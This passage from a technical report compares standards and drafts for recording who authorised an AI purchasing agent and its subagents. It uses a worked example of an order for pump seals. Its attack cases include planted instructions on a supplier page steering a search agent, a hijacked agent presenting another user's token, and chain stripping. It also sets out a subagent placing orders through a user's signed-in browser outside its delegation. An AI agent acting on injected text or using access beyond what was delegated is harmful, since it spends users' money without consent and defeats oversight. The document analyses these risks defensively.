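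The last field is unusual because it records that software expanded on what the user said. The draft treats the language model as untrusted for the same reason, but trusts the rest of the agent's software. However, a value of "medium" in the field doesn't identify which details the software added.

The framework also allows an administrator to assign tokens without asking the user. Those tokens would have no evidence of the user's consent, so an investigator can't assume that a user consented just because the company uses the framework. The draft, by employees of Alibaba, Cisco and Okta, expired on 18 September 2026. It mostly combines other specifications, including separate drafts on consent evidence and on recording delegation between agents.

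### When the user was vague

In the Ridgeline example, Dana knew exactly what she wanted. Suppose instead she had typed, "Get me some decent boots for the trip, nothing too expensive." She was thinking of a weekend in Vienna and about €100. The agent drafted open mandates for hiking boots, size 39, from East, for at most €250. Dana glanced at the screen and touched the fingerprint reader. Two days later, the agent bought a pair for €239.

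All of the designs would accept this purchase:

| Design | What it would record | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC consent record, extended to purchases | The text Dana saw, and when and how she agreed | Whether the text matched her request |
| AP2 | The limits in the mandate, and a purchase within them | Her words, for which neither mandate has a field |
| Lan and colleagues' gateway | The right agent and merchant, and a first use | That the agent had misread her |
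| Liu and colleagues' token | Her confirmation of the interpreted operation, and a label for how far it went beyond her words | Which details the agent added |

AP2 has a principle called "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action", and says that signed proof of intent addresses the risk of an agent misinterpreting its user. That claim is too strong, because here the agent inferred what Dana wanted before she signed. AP2 has no standard limit for "decent" or "not too expensive", so the agent had to either turn her words into item numbers and a price, or set only a merchant and a price.

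The conversion also disables one of AP2's safeguards. A merchant that is unsure what the user wants, for instance because the request doesn't name a specific product, can insist that the user confirm. East never saw Dana's message, only a checkout mandate that named specific boots in a specific size, so it had no reason to ask for confirmation.

The signature still proves some things:

| Statement | Does the signature prove it? |
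|---|---|
| Someone with the signing key signed exactly these limits | Yes |
| The limits haven't changed since | Yes |
| Dana saw the limits | Only if the trusted surface worked properly |
| Dana read and understood them | No |
| The limits were a fair reading of her request | No |

If the agent's provider signed with its own key, the third row depends on a statement from the company whose agent misread Dana's request. She could then plausibly claim that she never saw the screen. That claim would be harder to make if the signature used a credential from her bank, though she could still say she had asked for something else.

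An investigator needs her original words to judge the last row. The open mandates could include them, along with the source of each limit:

```
"request": "Get me some decent boots for the trip,
            nothing too expensive",
"limits": [
  {"item": "hiking boots",   "source": "agent"},
  {"size": "39",             "source": "past order"},
  {"max":  "EUR 250.00",     "source": "agent"},
  {"merchant": "East",       "source": "agent"}
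]
```

The app should copy the request directly from what Dana typed, since an agent that misunderstood her could also misquote her. Her message might be private, and AP2 aims to keep users' prompts from the other parties. Its format already lets the agent give East a hash in place of a field, and Dana or the provider can reveal the field in a dispute.

The investigator would then know that Dana never mentioned hiking or a price, and that the agent chose both. How strongly her signature shows that she accepted each limit would depend on what the screen displayed. If it said "at most €250.00", her signature is decent evidence that she accepted that price, even if she had hoped to pay less. It is poor evidence that she agreed to hiking boots if the screen described them only as "Ridgeline Pro GTX".

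## Delegation chains in OAuth tokens

A mandate can show what Dana authorized her own agent to do, but a different agent, T, ordered the seals from East, and Dana had never dealt with T. She gave the job to the purchasing agent, which handed the ordering to T two minutes later. A delegation chain lists such grants in order, from the principal to the agent that acted. OAuth has had a standard way to record one since 2020, and several drafts from 2026 try to make the record more informative.

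### Exchanging one token for another

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin et al., 2020) defines a request in which a program gives an authorization server one token and gets back another. Engineers often call the standard by its IETF number, RFC 8693.

Suppose the purchasing agent already has a token to act for Dana at East. T can then get its own token like this:

1. The purchasing agent passes its token to T along with the job.
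2. T sends that token to East's authorization server as the "subject_token", which represents the person T wants to act for. T adds an "actor_token", which identifies T. It can also name the service it wants to call and ask for fewer scopes than the first token allowed.
3. The server validates both tokens and decides under its own rules whether T may act for Dana.
4. The server issues a new token. The subject ("sub") is still Dana, and the actor ("act") is T.
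5. T shows the new token to East's ordering service.

The actor token in step 2 is optional. Without it, T can get only an impersonation token, and East would log the order as Dana's own.

The exchange also leaves the first token valid. If that token works at East's ordering service, T could use it instead of the new one, and East's log would record T's order under the purchasing agent's name. Jones and colleagues leave it to each implementation whether revoking the first token also revokes the second, so an investigator who learns that the purchasing agent's token was invalid by 10:10 can't assume that T's was too.

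In step 3, the server can look in the subject token for a claim called "may_act", which names a party that is allowed to become the actor:

```
"may_act": { "sub": "harbor-agent-T" }
```

So "may_act" shows who was eligible to act for Dana, while the party that actually did is in "act". In the standard's worked example, "may_act" is in the subject token but not in the new one, so somebody would have to keep the subject token, or a record of its claims, to prove that T was eligible. Including "may_act" is optional, and it can be hard to fill in for agents, because the server may issue the purchasing agent's token before that agent has decided to start T.

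The standard requires the server to validate each token, but not to check that the two belong to the same job. Suppose the purchasing agent had also done work that morning for Lena, the head of purchasing, and had kept her token. An attacker who hijacked the agent could make it send Lena's token, instead of Dana's, to T. Both tokens in T's request would be genuine, so unless the server made further checks, it would issue a properly signed token in which T acts for Lena, who knew nothing about the seals. A "may_act" claim in Lena's token would prevent this only if it named an agent other than T.

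### Reading the nested token

If the purchasing agent's token already listed it as an actor, the server can keep that entry and wrap T's entry around it:

```
{
  "iss": "east-login",
  "aud": "east-orders",
  "sub": "dana",
  "scope": "orders.create",
  "exp": 1793615400,
  "act": {
    "sub": "harbor-agent-T",
    "act": {
      "sub": "harbor-purchasing-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

From the outside in, the token lists Dana as the person it is for, T as the actor working for her now, and the purchasing agent as the actor before T. Authority traveled in a different order, from Dana to the purchasing agent and then to T. The purchasing agent is in the innermost entry because it is the earliest actor.

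The inner entries do little more than identify the agents. Expiry times and audiences have no meaning inside "act", so the standard leaves them out. The token doesn't show when the purchasing agent handed over the job, how much it was allowed to spend, or that Omar gave his approval.

Jones and colleagues also require a service to consider only the top-level claims and the current actor when it decides whether to grant access. The earlier actors, named in the inner entries, are "informational only". Suppose East had already stopped trusting the purchasing agent after a run of odd orders. Under this rule, East's ordering service would still have to ignore the agent's name inside T's token and judge the order on Dana, T and the scope.

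An investigator therefore can't treat East's acceptance of the order as evidence that East checked the purchasing agent. The inner entry is still useful evidence of the route, but it was written by the authorization server and signed by neither agent. A missing entry is weaker evidence, because the server decides whether to include earlier actors, so a token that names only Dana and T could come from a chain of one agent or five.

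S isn't in the token either, because it only searched for suppliers, which needed no permission from East, so it never exchanged a token. If planted instructions on a supplier's page led S to recommend East, the agent that did most to cause the order would be missing from every token in the chain.

### Recording the first hop

Token exchange starts from an existing subject token. The standard doesn't specify how Dana first authorized the purchasing agent, so other designs cover that step.

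Senarath and Dissanayaka (2025), in *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, would record it when the user signs in. Harbor's purchasing software sends Dana to East's authorization server with an extra parameter, "requested_actor", that identifies the purchasing agent. The server can show her a screen with the name of the software, the name of the agent and the scopes. If she agrees, the server issues a one-time code tied to all three parties: Dana, the software and the agent. The software has to hand in the code together with a token that identifies the agent, and the server checks that this is the agent Dana agreed to. The resulting access token then has separate claims for each of them:

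```
"sub": "dana",
"azp": "harbor-purchasing",
"act": { "sub": "harbor-purchasing-agent" }
```

This would clearly improve on a token that names only Dana and the software. However, under the draft, the server "may" display a consent screen, and the screen "should" name the agent. A server could follow the draft and still show Dana a screen that mentions only Harbor's software. The token proves that the server linked this agent to Dana's authorization, but an investigator would need the server's record of the screen to know whether she saw the agent's name. The draft expired in February 2026.

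In a 2025 paper, *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues proposed a different record of the first hop. They would add two tokens to OAuth and OpenID Connect, a sign-in standard built on OAuth. One token describes the agent, and the other, a delegation token, links the agent to the user and sets out what the agent may do. This is useful to an investigator because the user's identity, the agent's identity and the grant between them are separate pieces of evidence. For example, a company could replace the agent's credential without rewriting what Dana had agreed to.

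### Three gaps in "act"

Even with a well-documented first hop, the nested token has little to offer on the second. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, identify three gaps:

| Gap | Effect on the order for seals |
|---|---|
| "act" doesn't record the limits at each hop | East sees that T may create orders, but not whether the purchasing agent had the same permission or a wider one |
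| The delegating agent leaves no proof | Only the server vouches that the purchasing agent chose T |
| Nothing pauses the handoff for the user's consent | The purchasing agent can bring in T without Dana knowing |

This draft would add a `delegation_chain` claim next to "act". The same four people wrote both this draft and the framework that puts evidence of consent in an access token, and the two drafts are designed to work together.

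### The delegation_chain claim

The claim is a list of records, one for each time an agent hands authority to another, with the most recent first. If East's server used it, T's token would have one record:

| Field | Status | Value for T |
|---|---|---|
| delegator_id | Required | The purchasing agent |
| delegatee_id | Required | T |
| delegation_timestamp | Required | 10:07 on 2 November 2026 |
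| scope | Optional | orders.create |
| delegated_policy | Optional | A rule that software can evaluate, such as "total at most €2,000" |
| operation_summary | Optional | "Order pump seals" |
| root_evidence_ref | Needed in some deployments | A reference to Dana's original consent |
| delegator_signature | Recommended | The purchasing agent's signature |
| as_signature | Required | The authorization server's signature |

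The two identifiers are addresses that lead to the agents' public keys, which a service can use to check their signatures. The draft is unclear about whether Dana's grant to the purchasing agent gets a record. Its examples begin with the first handoff between agents, but a later passage includes the user's grant among the records. An auditor would need to know which is right before deciding that a record was missing.

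Both signatures cover the same fields, which software first puts in a fixed format. The server's signature shows that the server accepted the handoff. The agent's signature is meant to stop the server from inventing a handoff and the agent from denying a real one. Liu and colleagues say it confirms that the delegator "explicitly consented", which makes the agent sound too much like a person. The signature shows that some program with the purchasing agent's key signed the record, which a hijacked agent would also do.

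Neither signature covers the other records in the list. Suppose T had passed the order on to another subagent, U, creating a second record. If the server signed a token with only the second record, both signatures on that record would still be valid, and T would look like the agent that Dana had authorized herself. The server can do this, but the agents can't, because the server's signature on the whole token protects the list from them.

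Each record adds roughly 500 to 1,000 bytes to the token. At the recommended maximum of five hops, the records could add 5 KB, and many web servers accept only about 8 KB of headers. Liu and colleagues therefore allow a token to contain a link to the full chain, which is stored on the authorization server. Harbor would then need to save its own copy of the chain, because the link might no longer work when an investigator needs it.

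### Narrowing at each hop

Attenuation is the rule that each step may narrow the authority it passes on but never widen it. Liu and colleagues require the server to enforce this rule before issuing a token, and the receiving service must check the scopes again.

Simple scopes are easy to compare. If the purchasing agent could create and cancel orders, it could give T permission only to create them. Policies are harder, because a general policy language can express rules that software can't reliably compare. In such cases the draft lets the service rely on the server's signature as evidence that the server compared them.

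In one of the draft's examples, agent A lets agent B do anything labeled "cart_op", and B then lets agent C do an "inventory_check" on item 123. C's permission looks narrower because it covers a single item, but B's policy doesn't mention inventory, so B seems to have passed on a permission it never had. A fuller example at the end of the draft gives B "inventory_op" as well. Even then, software would need a rule that an inventory check is a kind of inventory operation to confirm that C's permission falls within B's.

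In the fuller example, the user had agreed to "Allow shopping assistant to manage cart". According to a note in the token, the assistant then delegated inventory operations. The narrowing rule can't detect this mismatch because it compares each agent's permission only with the previous agent's. If agent A starts with more permission than the user meant to give, every later delegation can be narrower and still exceed what the user agreed to.

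The records can also omit the limits, because both the scope and the policy are optional. A minimal record contains only the two agents, the time, a summary and the server's signature. Each hop's scope is then in that hop's own token. East sees only the last token, so it would have no earlier scope to compare with that token's scope, although the draft requires the comparison. A minimal record also lacks the delegating agent's signature, so it would leave the first two of the three gaps open.

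### Pausing to ask the user

In the flow above, T requested its own token. Under Liu and colleagues' design, the purchasing agent makes the request and names T as the recipient, which gives the server a chance to stop and ask Dana:

1. The server refuses the request for now and returns a web address.
2. The purchasing agent opens the address in Dana's browser.
3. The server shows Dana who T is, what it would be allowed to do, and whether the handoff goes to another organization.
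4. Dana approves or refuses.
5. If she approves, the purchasing agent repeats its request and the server issues T's token.

The server should normally ask the user when an agent is new to them, when the operation is risky, or when authority passes to another organization. T is new to Dana and would be spending money, so the server should ask Dana about it. The server can skip the question if Dana has already given a general approval, such as letting the purchasing agent use any of Harbor's ordering agents.

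If Harbor starts a subagent with a new identifier for every order, Dana would have to approve each one, and people tend to approve repeated prompts without much thought. A general approval would spare her the prompts, but then she wouldn't see which agent was acting for her.

The pause doesn't capture Omar's approval either, because the server prompts Dana, the user whose authority the agents are using. A manager's approval under Harbor's rule needs a separate record.

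The delegation record also has no field for Dana's answer. Its consent reference points to her original grant to the purchasing agent, not to any later decision about T. The server should log each time it doesn't ask her, and may note this elsewhere in the token, but East couldn't tell from the record itself whether Dana had approved T or the server had decided not to ask.

### What the service checks

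When T presents its token, East's ordering service would make these checks:

1. The signature on the whole token is valid.
2. So is the server's signature on each record, and each agent's signature if there is one.
3. The records connect, with each agent passing on authority that it had received, and the times are in order.
4. The last recipient in the chain is the current actor in "act", and is also the agent presenting the token.
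5. No scope has widened along the way, and the last one covers the order.
6. Dana's original grant is still valid.
7. Nobody has revoked any of the agents in the chain.

The draft only recommends some of these, including the checks on the agents' signatures and on whether they are still active.

The formula for step 3 contains a mistake. Take two handoffs, listed with the most recent first:

```
record 0:  B -> C
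record 1:  A -> B
```

The formula requires A, the delegator in record 1, to match C, the recipient in record 0. It should compare the recipient in record 1 with the delegator in record 0, since both are B. The explanation next to the formula is correct, so this is probably a slip, but software that followed the formula would reject the draft's two-hop example.

Under step 7, East would have to reject T's order if Harbor had revoked the identity of the purchasing agent, an earlier agent in the chain. The rule about "act" forbids rejecting an order for that reason, but the draft can require it without changing the meaning of "act" because it puts the history in a separate claim. The draft also treats a chain as invalid once any agent's keys have expired. This makes sense for a live order, but an accountant who ran the same check in January would probably find the chain "invalid" because T's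 keys had expired. The accountant needs to know whether the keys were valid at 10:12 on 2 November.

Liu and colleagues also consider chain stripping, in which an agent removes the records of earlier hops before presenting the token. The signature on the whole token prevents this, because any change to the records invalidates the signature. If the token is only a reference string that the service can't read, the service has to get the chain from the authorization server and ignore any version the agent supplies.

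The signature protects only the hops that the server recorded. If T privately asked another agent to choose the supplier and then sent the order itself, no chain would include that agent. The draft also covers only linear chains and defers cases where several paths lead to the same agent.

### Rival designs

The other drafts differ mainly in who vouches for an earlier hop and how much of the chain a service gets to see.

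*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) keeps the nested "act" claim and makes its entries more precise. Each entry must identify the organization whose naming system the agent's identifier belongs to, so that East can tell Harbor's "agent-T" from another customer's. It should also include the type of actor, such as an AI agent or an ordinary service. The same structure would work in several kinds of OAuth token. The draft leaves each deployment to decide who may act for whom, so East couldn't use it to determine whether Dana had allowed T to act for her.

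A companion draft, *OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance* (McGuinness, 2026), adds evidence about earlier hops. The server that adds an agent to the chain also signs a receipt for that hop, and later servers must pass on the receipt unchanged. Each receipt contains a hash of the one before it, so if a server dropped the oldest receipt, the next one would refer to a missing receipt and the check would fail.

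Receipts are most useful when the chain crosses from one organization to another. Suppose Harbor ran its own authorization server, and T exchanged a credential from that server for its final token at East's server. A receipt would let East's ordering service check the Harbor server's signature on Harbor's hop. Liu and colleagues are inconsistent about how this check works. In one passage, the service checks each record with the key of the server that issued it. In another, the receiving server re-signs all the earlier records, so the service needs only that server's key. The second method is simpler, but the token would no longer contain the Harbor server's signature.

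McGuinness notes that receipts don't prove what scope or expiry time applied at an earlier hop, and that they aren't meant to provide non-repudiation. They may also cover only the most recent part of a chain, unless the service requires a complete set. Under another related draft on the IETF's site, each agent would also sign its own hop.

Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, offer six profiles, which combine two kinds of evidence with three levels of disclosure:

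| What the service sees | Server vouches for the chain | Agents also sign each step |
|---|---|---|
| The complete chain | declared-full | verified-full |
| A selection made by the server, or no actors at all | declared-subset | verified-subset |
| Only the current actor | declared-actor-only | verified-actor-only |

The server assigns a job one profile and one identifier at the start, and neither changes during the job. In the verified profiles, each new token also contains a running commitment, a hash-based value that ties the latest step to all the earlier ones. The agents' signatures are separate from the commitment, so someone has to keep them if an auditor will need to check them later.

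The levels of disclosure protect privacy, since a complete chain would show every supplier how Harbor divides up its purchasing. But shortened chains are easy to misread. If Harbor used an actor-only profile, East's log would list only T for this order, as it would if Dana had given the job to T directly, so the log should also record the profile's name.

The draft also lets a recipient sign an acknowledgment that it accepted responsibility for a hop. The other designs record that the purchasing agent gave T the job, but not that T accepted it. T's acknowledgment would help if the order had never gone out and Harbor wanted to know which agent had failed to act.

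Transaction tokens apply after East's ordering service accepts T's order, when the service may call East's stock system and then its billing system. A transaction token carries the original user's identity and the request's context through these calls, so the billing system receives more than the ordering service's name. Transaction tokens have no common format for listing agents, and McGuinness's actor profile would give them one.

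### Standards and drafts

Flanagan (2026) warns in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that discussion in the IETF's OAuth working group doesn't make a proposal a standard. Anyone can submit an individual draft, which expires after six months unless its authors renew it. A working group adopts only some of these drafts, and an adopted draft is still far from a finished standard.

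| Design | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Token exchange, with "act" and "may_act" | Proposed standard since January 2020 |
| Transaction tokens | Working-group draft |
| Identity chaining, for carrying a user's identity from one organization's server to another's | Working-group draft |
| On-behalf-of tokens with "requested_actor" | Individual draft, expired in February 2026 |
| delegation_chain | Individual draft, expires on 8 December 2026 |
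| Actor chains, with six profiles | Individual draft, expires on 17 December 2026 |
| Actor receipts | Individual draft, with a version from April that expired on 29 October 2026 |
| Actor profile | Individual draft, with a first version that expired on 1 November 2026 |

All the designs that add evidence about earlier hops are individual drafts. The two working-group drafts help carry Dana's identity from one system to the next, but neither has a common format for a history of delegation between agents. The nested "act" claim is the only standard way for a company to record the chain today.

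### Trusting the authorization server

A common objection is that all these designs require trusting the authorization server. In the Harbor example, that server belongs to East, the seller. If the two companies went to court over the €1,930 order, East would have written the record of how Harbor's agents divided the work.

The objection matters little when East is deciding whether to accept an order, because East's ordering service already accepts any token that East's server signs. A dishonest server could issue a token for an order that nobody had requested, without tampering with the chain. Liu and colleagues call the server the "central trust anchor".

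The objection is much stronger when the chain is evidence in a dispute, because then the server's honesty may be part of the question. The designs differ in how many parties would have to be dishonest, or have their keys stolen, to forge a record that the purchasing agent passed authority to T:

| Design | Who could forge the hop |
|---|---|
| Nested "act" | The server that issued the last token |
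| delegation_chain, minimal record | The server |
| delegation_chain with the agent's signature | The server, together with someone who has the purchasing agent's key |
| Actor receipts | The server that signed the receipt for that hop |
| Verified actor chain | The server, together with someone who has the purchasing agent's key |

The agent's signature adds real protection if East runs the server and Harbor holds the agent's key, because East alone could not forge the hop. If Harbor's IT department runs both the server and the agents, one intruder could get both keys, and the second signature would add much less.

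These signatures also protect the handoffs between agents better than they protect the initial grant. None of the designs in the table requires Dana's own signature. The evidence that she authorized the purchasing agent is the server's statement that she signed in and agreed, whereas an AP2 mandate can be signed with a credential that her bank issued. An investigator might therefore be able to prove with little doubt that the purchasing agent chose T, but still have to rely on East's statement that Dana chose the purchasing agent. Harbor can reduce this dependence by keeping its own log of Dana's request and of every token its agents ask for. Some newer tokens let an agent add a hop without contacting a server.

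In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues concluded that no production-ready standard lets every service along a chain of several agents verify the chain back to the original human. They gave two reasons. No widely deployed token format contained a verifiable chain, and services had no shared vocabulary for comparing scopes from one hop to the next. Several of the drafts address the first problem, although none is a finished standard. The second is mostly unaddressed, because Liu and colleagues leave the comparison of policies to each implementation and McGuinness's receipts don't cover past scopes. If Harbor calls a permission "orders.create" and East calls it "purchase:write", East's software can't determine, even from a correctly signed chain, whether the purchasing agent gave T more permission than it had.

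## Delegation chains that agents sign themselves

Under token exchange, T had to get its token from East's authorization server. Other designs let whoever holds a token narrow its permissions and pass it on without contacting a server. In some of them, each agent also signs the handoff with its own key.

### Macaroons

The idea predates AI agents. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) described a token that carries a list of restrictions, called caveats. Any holder can add a restriction, and a request has to satisfy all of them.

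The signature uses HMAC, a hash that depends on a secret key as well as on the text. The service that issues the macaroon chooses a root key K and computes the first signature from an identifier. Each later signature is the keyed hash of the next restriction, with the previous signature as the key:

s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, restriction i)

Suppose East has given the purchasing agent a macaroon for creating and canceling Harbor's orders. Before passing it to T, the agent adds two restrictions (the hash values are made up):

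```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "harbor-4471")                = 3be1...
s1 = HMAC(s0, "operation = orders.create")  = c07a...
s2 = HMAC(s1, "total <= 2000 EUR")          = 58d4...
```

T receives the identifier, the two restrictions and s2, but not s0 or s1. When T places an order, East recomputes the signatures from K, confirms that the last one is s2, and checks the order against both restrictions. T can't remove the €2,000 limit, because a token without it would need the signature s1, which T could get from s2 only by running the keyed hash backward. T can add another restriction, using s2 as the key, before passing the token to another agent.

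East now receives the limit and would refuse an order for €5,000. This works only if T never had the earlier version of the macaroon. If the purchasing agent sent T its own macaroon by mistake, T could create or cancel orders of any size.

A macaroon can also require confirmation from a third party. Suppose the purchasing agent had added a restriction that Harbor's approval service must confirm each order:

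1. The purchasing agent creates a fresh key and puts two encrypted copies in the restriction, one for the approval service and one for East.
2. T asks the approval service to confirm an order from East for €1,930.
3. If the service finds a matching approval, it uses the fresh key to make a second macaroon, limited to that order.
4. T ties the two macaroons together with a hash, so that nobody can reuse the confirmation with another token, and sends both to East.

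Omar had approved only North at €1,850, so the service would refuse at step 3 and East would reject the order.

Macaroons are much weaker as a record of who delegated to whom. The signature shows that whoever added a restriction held the previous version of the token, but doesn't identify them. If three more agents had handled the token without adding anything, East would see the same macaroon.

### Shared keys and public keys

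Only the service with the root key can check a macaroon. East can't safely give that key to an accountant, because anyone who has it can write a macaroon with any restrictions or none. Even if East revealed the key in court, Harbor could claim that East had created the token afterwards. Ordinary message authentication codes have the same weakness.

A public-key signature on the handoff avoids this problem, because the key that checks it can't forge anything.

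The original argument for macaroons was mainly speed. Birgisson and colleagues measured 2.8 microseconds for an HMAC on their server and 458 microseconds for a signature with RSA, a common public-key method. This argument is weaker for agents, because their AI models often take a second or more to respond and newer signature methods are faster than RSA.

*CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) uses macaroons in a system where a central identity server selects the permissions that match a user's request. Agents can then narrow the token's permissions themselves, which was 30 times faster than OAuth token exchange in the paper's tests. The server chose the right permissions for about 90% of test requests, and if it leaves out a permission, no agent later in the chain can add it.

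However, services in this system still send each macaroon to the central server for checking. Agents can delegate permissions while the server is down, but the recipients can't use them until it is back up. The server may also have no record of a handoff that didn't lead to a request, whereas with token exchange it takes part in every handoff.

Google DeepMind's "Intelligent AI Delegation" (2026) also builds on macaroons, according to Prakash's *AIP* (2026). It proposes "delegation capability tokens" for agents but includes no protocol or implementation, so nobody can yet test how well the tokens would work.

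### Three designs for agents

Three designs from 2026 add information about the agents themselves: Dalugoda's Human Delegation Provenance (HDP), Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP), and Patil's SentinelAgent, which is meant for US federal agencies.

| | HDP | AIP | SentinelAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the chain | The human's identifier, the request in words, a session identifier, limits and an expiry time | The issuer's identity, permitted tools, budget, maximum depth and expiry time | The user, the goal, permissions, policies and an expiry time |
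| Each handoff | The agent, the time, a summary of the action and the number of the previous hop | Both agents, the narrower permissions and a reason | Both agents, permissions, policies, the purpose and a hash of the previous token |
| Signer of each handoff | The issuer, in version 0.1 | The agent that delegates | A central service |

HDP has the clearest record of the human. It requires an identifier for the person, although this can be a code that only Harbor understands. A second person can issue a linked token, so Dana's request and Omar's approval could each be signed. But HDP records limits without enforcing them, and its hop records have no field for narrower permissions. An investigator could learn that Dana set a limit of €2,000, but not what the purchasing agent allowed T to spend.

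Each hop signature in HDP covers the human's original authorization and all the earlier hops, so nobody can remove an agent from the middle of the chain undetected. In version 0.1, however, the issuer's key signs every hop. As Dalugoda acknowledges, the signature therefore shows that the issuer recorded the hop, not that the agent produced it. Signatures from the agents' own keys are planned for version 0.2.

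AIP comes closest to a chain that agents sign themselves. It uses Biscuit, an existing token format in which each holder can add a signed block. The first block sets the limits, and each delegating agent adds a block that may narrow them. When the work is done, the last agent can add a block with a hash of the result and the cost. That agent is reporting on its own work, so its signature proves only that it made the report. The first block may name a company's system instead of a person, and Harbor would then need another record to identify Dana.

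In AIP, the agent that starts a short-lived subagent generates the subagent's keys, which also weakens the evidence. If the purchasing agent generated T's keys, it would have had T's private key, at least briefly, so T's signature couldn't prove that T, rather than the purchasing agent, had signed. Harbor could avoid this by having T generate its own key pair and send only the public key.

SentinelAgent links tokens by hash, so an investigator can follow them from T's token back to the user. But a central service signs every token with a shared secret, and agents can't sign anything themselves. An outsider therefore has to trust the service, as with a macaroon. Patil calls the service a "single point of trust" and simulated a version in which two of three servers have to agree.

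### What the tests measured

| Design | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AIP, one hop | 1,000 checks on one computer | 0.049 ms on average in Rust, 0.189 ms in Python |
| AIP, five delegations | 100 checks | 0.745 ms in Rust, 0.447 ms in Python |
| AIP, size | Tokens with up to five delegations | 340 to 380 bytes per delegation, under 2.5 KB in total |
| AIP with two calls to an AI model | 10 runs | 2.35 ms out of 2,749 ms |
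| AIP, attacks | Six kinds, 100 attempts each | All 600 rejected |
| SentinelAgent | 150 attacks and 366 harmless cases | Every attack caught, no false alarms |

Patil quotes the 0.049 ms figure as AIP's speed for chains of several agents, but it applies to a simple token with no delegation blocks. A chain of five takes about fifteen times as long, which is still under a millisecond and negligible next to the time an AI model takes. Dalugoda estimates that a ten-hop HDP token takes under 2 ms and 4 to 8 KB, but doesn't describe a test that supports either figure.

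Prakash is AIP's sole author and also wrote the attacks. They were:

- using a tool outside the permissions
- delegating more often than allowed
- presenting an expired token
- presenting a token signed with the wrong key
- leaving the reason for a handoff blank
- changing a character in a token

An ordinary signed token stopped all of these attacks except excess delegation and the blank reason. AIP did better because it has rules against those two and the ordinary token does not. Repeating each attack 100 times adds little evidence, because the software makes the same check every time. The tests show that the code enforces its rules on these inputs, but not that the rules would stop an outside attacker who tried something else. For example, an agent that wrote "task" as its reason would pass the check for blank reasons.

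Prakash lists several problems that AIP doesn't prevent, including stolen keys, agents that collude, and misuse within the permitted limits. T's order from East would be misuse of this kind. The budget is also weak protection because AIP treats it as a ceiling for each token and relies on other software to add up the spending.

Patil likewise designed both SentinelAgent and its benchmark, and acknowledges building each type of attack so that one of the system's checks could catch it. One check compares a subagent's task with the user's original goal. On its own, it caught only 13% of attacks whose wording Patil had carefully disguised, though the other checks stopped them. Such attacks are hard to catch partly because the same task description can fit innocent or harmful work. A signed chain would preserve the wording of "Assess applicant records for potential program ineligibility", but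 it wouldn't show whether the agent intended a routine review or an attempt to deny benefits unfairly.

### Between organizations

When East receives its first order from Harbor's agent, it needs Harbor's public key to check the signatures. It also needs some reason to believe that the key is Harbor's.

Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, separates finding a key from connecting it to the real company. Companies can solve the first problem technically by publishing their keys where everyone can look, but the second requires an initial act of trust that no protocol can remove. East needs to extend this trust only once if Harbor signs each new key with the old one.

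Reece's draft, from August 2026, sets out ten requirements but no mechanism for meeting them. One is that East should be able to check an order without contacting Harbor at that moment. A live check adds delay, fails whenever Harbor's server does, and reveals to Harbor each time its agent acts. Without a live check, East has to rely on a stored list of revocations that may be out of date, so Reece wants East to set a maximum age for the list and refuse orders when the list is older than that.

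If Harbor requires a manager to approve any order above €1,000, that rule should also travel with the delegated authority, and no agent along the way should be able to remove it. East should accept each approval only once, but a refused order shouldn't use it up. If it did, T could waste Omar's approval by submitting an order with a small mistake, and someone who did this repeatedly could make Omar approve orders all day.

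Reece lists two implementations reported by others, neither of which fully carries the approval rule inside the chain, and suspects that current token formats are the obstacle. A macaroon's third-party restriction can carry such a rule, but only the issuing service could check the token, and that service would still have to stop anyone from using the approval twice.

A valid chain can also be irrelevant to what the agent did. Suppose T shows East a proper chain for one order, then places another through Dana's browser, where she is still signed in. The chain verifies, but the browser order didn't depend on it. Reece therefore calls for a verifier that can't rule out such a bypass to report "indeterminate" when asked whether the delegation governed the action.

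### Delegation as a verifiable credential

A verifiable credential is a signed statement that its holder can show to others. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes an issuer that makes the statement, a holder that keeps it, and a verifier that checks it. Harbor could issue the purchasing agent a credential that allows it to order supplies for Dana until 10:30, and East could check it.

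Each credential covers one grant, so T would need a credential from the purchasing agent and would have to present it along with the purchasing agent's own. If T presented only its own credential, East would know that some agent had authorized T, but not where that agent got its authority.

In this approach, agents usually have decentralized identifiers, which they can create from a public key without asking a central registrar. This suits software that people copy and delete quickly. But such an identifier shows only who controls a key, so East still faces Reece's problem of connecting the key to Harbor. Ramil and colleagues add a delegation layer that ties an agent's actions to a responsible human for a limited time. The registry for identifiers and revocations is generally a blockchain, which Veski and colleagues consider too heavy for ordinary work between agents. They cite a test of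 one such design in which AI models had to process the credentials themselves, which added considerable overhead. Ordinary software could do this instead, but Harbor and East would still depend on the registry.

### Chains that branch and rejoin

The purchasing agent gave work to both S and T, so its chain had two branches. HDP's numbered list is poorly suited to branches. The purchasing agent would be hop 1, and S and T would each add a hop 2 to their own copy of the token. Nobody could simply combine the copies afterward, because HDP rejects a chain with two hops of the same number.

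Branches can also rejoin. Suppose Harbor's stock agent separately allows T to place orders, and T passes deliveries to another agent, D:

```
purchasing agent ──┐
                   ├──> T ──> D
stock agent ───────┘
```

At 10:10 an administrator withdraws the purchasing agent's delegation to T. If the software disables T and everything below it, Harbor's stock orders stop too, which nobody intended. The software could also disable too little. If T has no other source of authority, D should lose its authority too, but if D belongs to a courier company, software that searches only Harbor's own records would miss D.

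Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define which agents should lose authority when someone withdraws a delegation e from a network G:

revoked(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

Here reach(G) is the set of agents that can trace their authority back to a trusted starting point, and the backslash means "except for". The software lists every authorized agent, removes the delegation, and rebuilds the list. Agents missing from the new list lose their authority. T and D would both stay on the list because of the stock agent.

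Software that withdraws several delegations at once must calculate their combined effect. Removing only one of T's two sources disables nobody, so calculating each withdrawal separately and combining the results would leave T and D active, when removing both sources should disable them.

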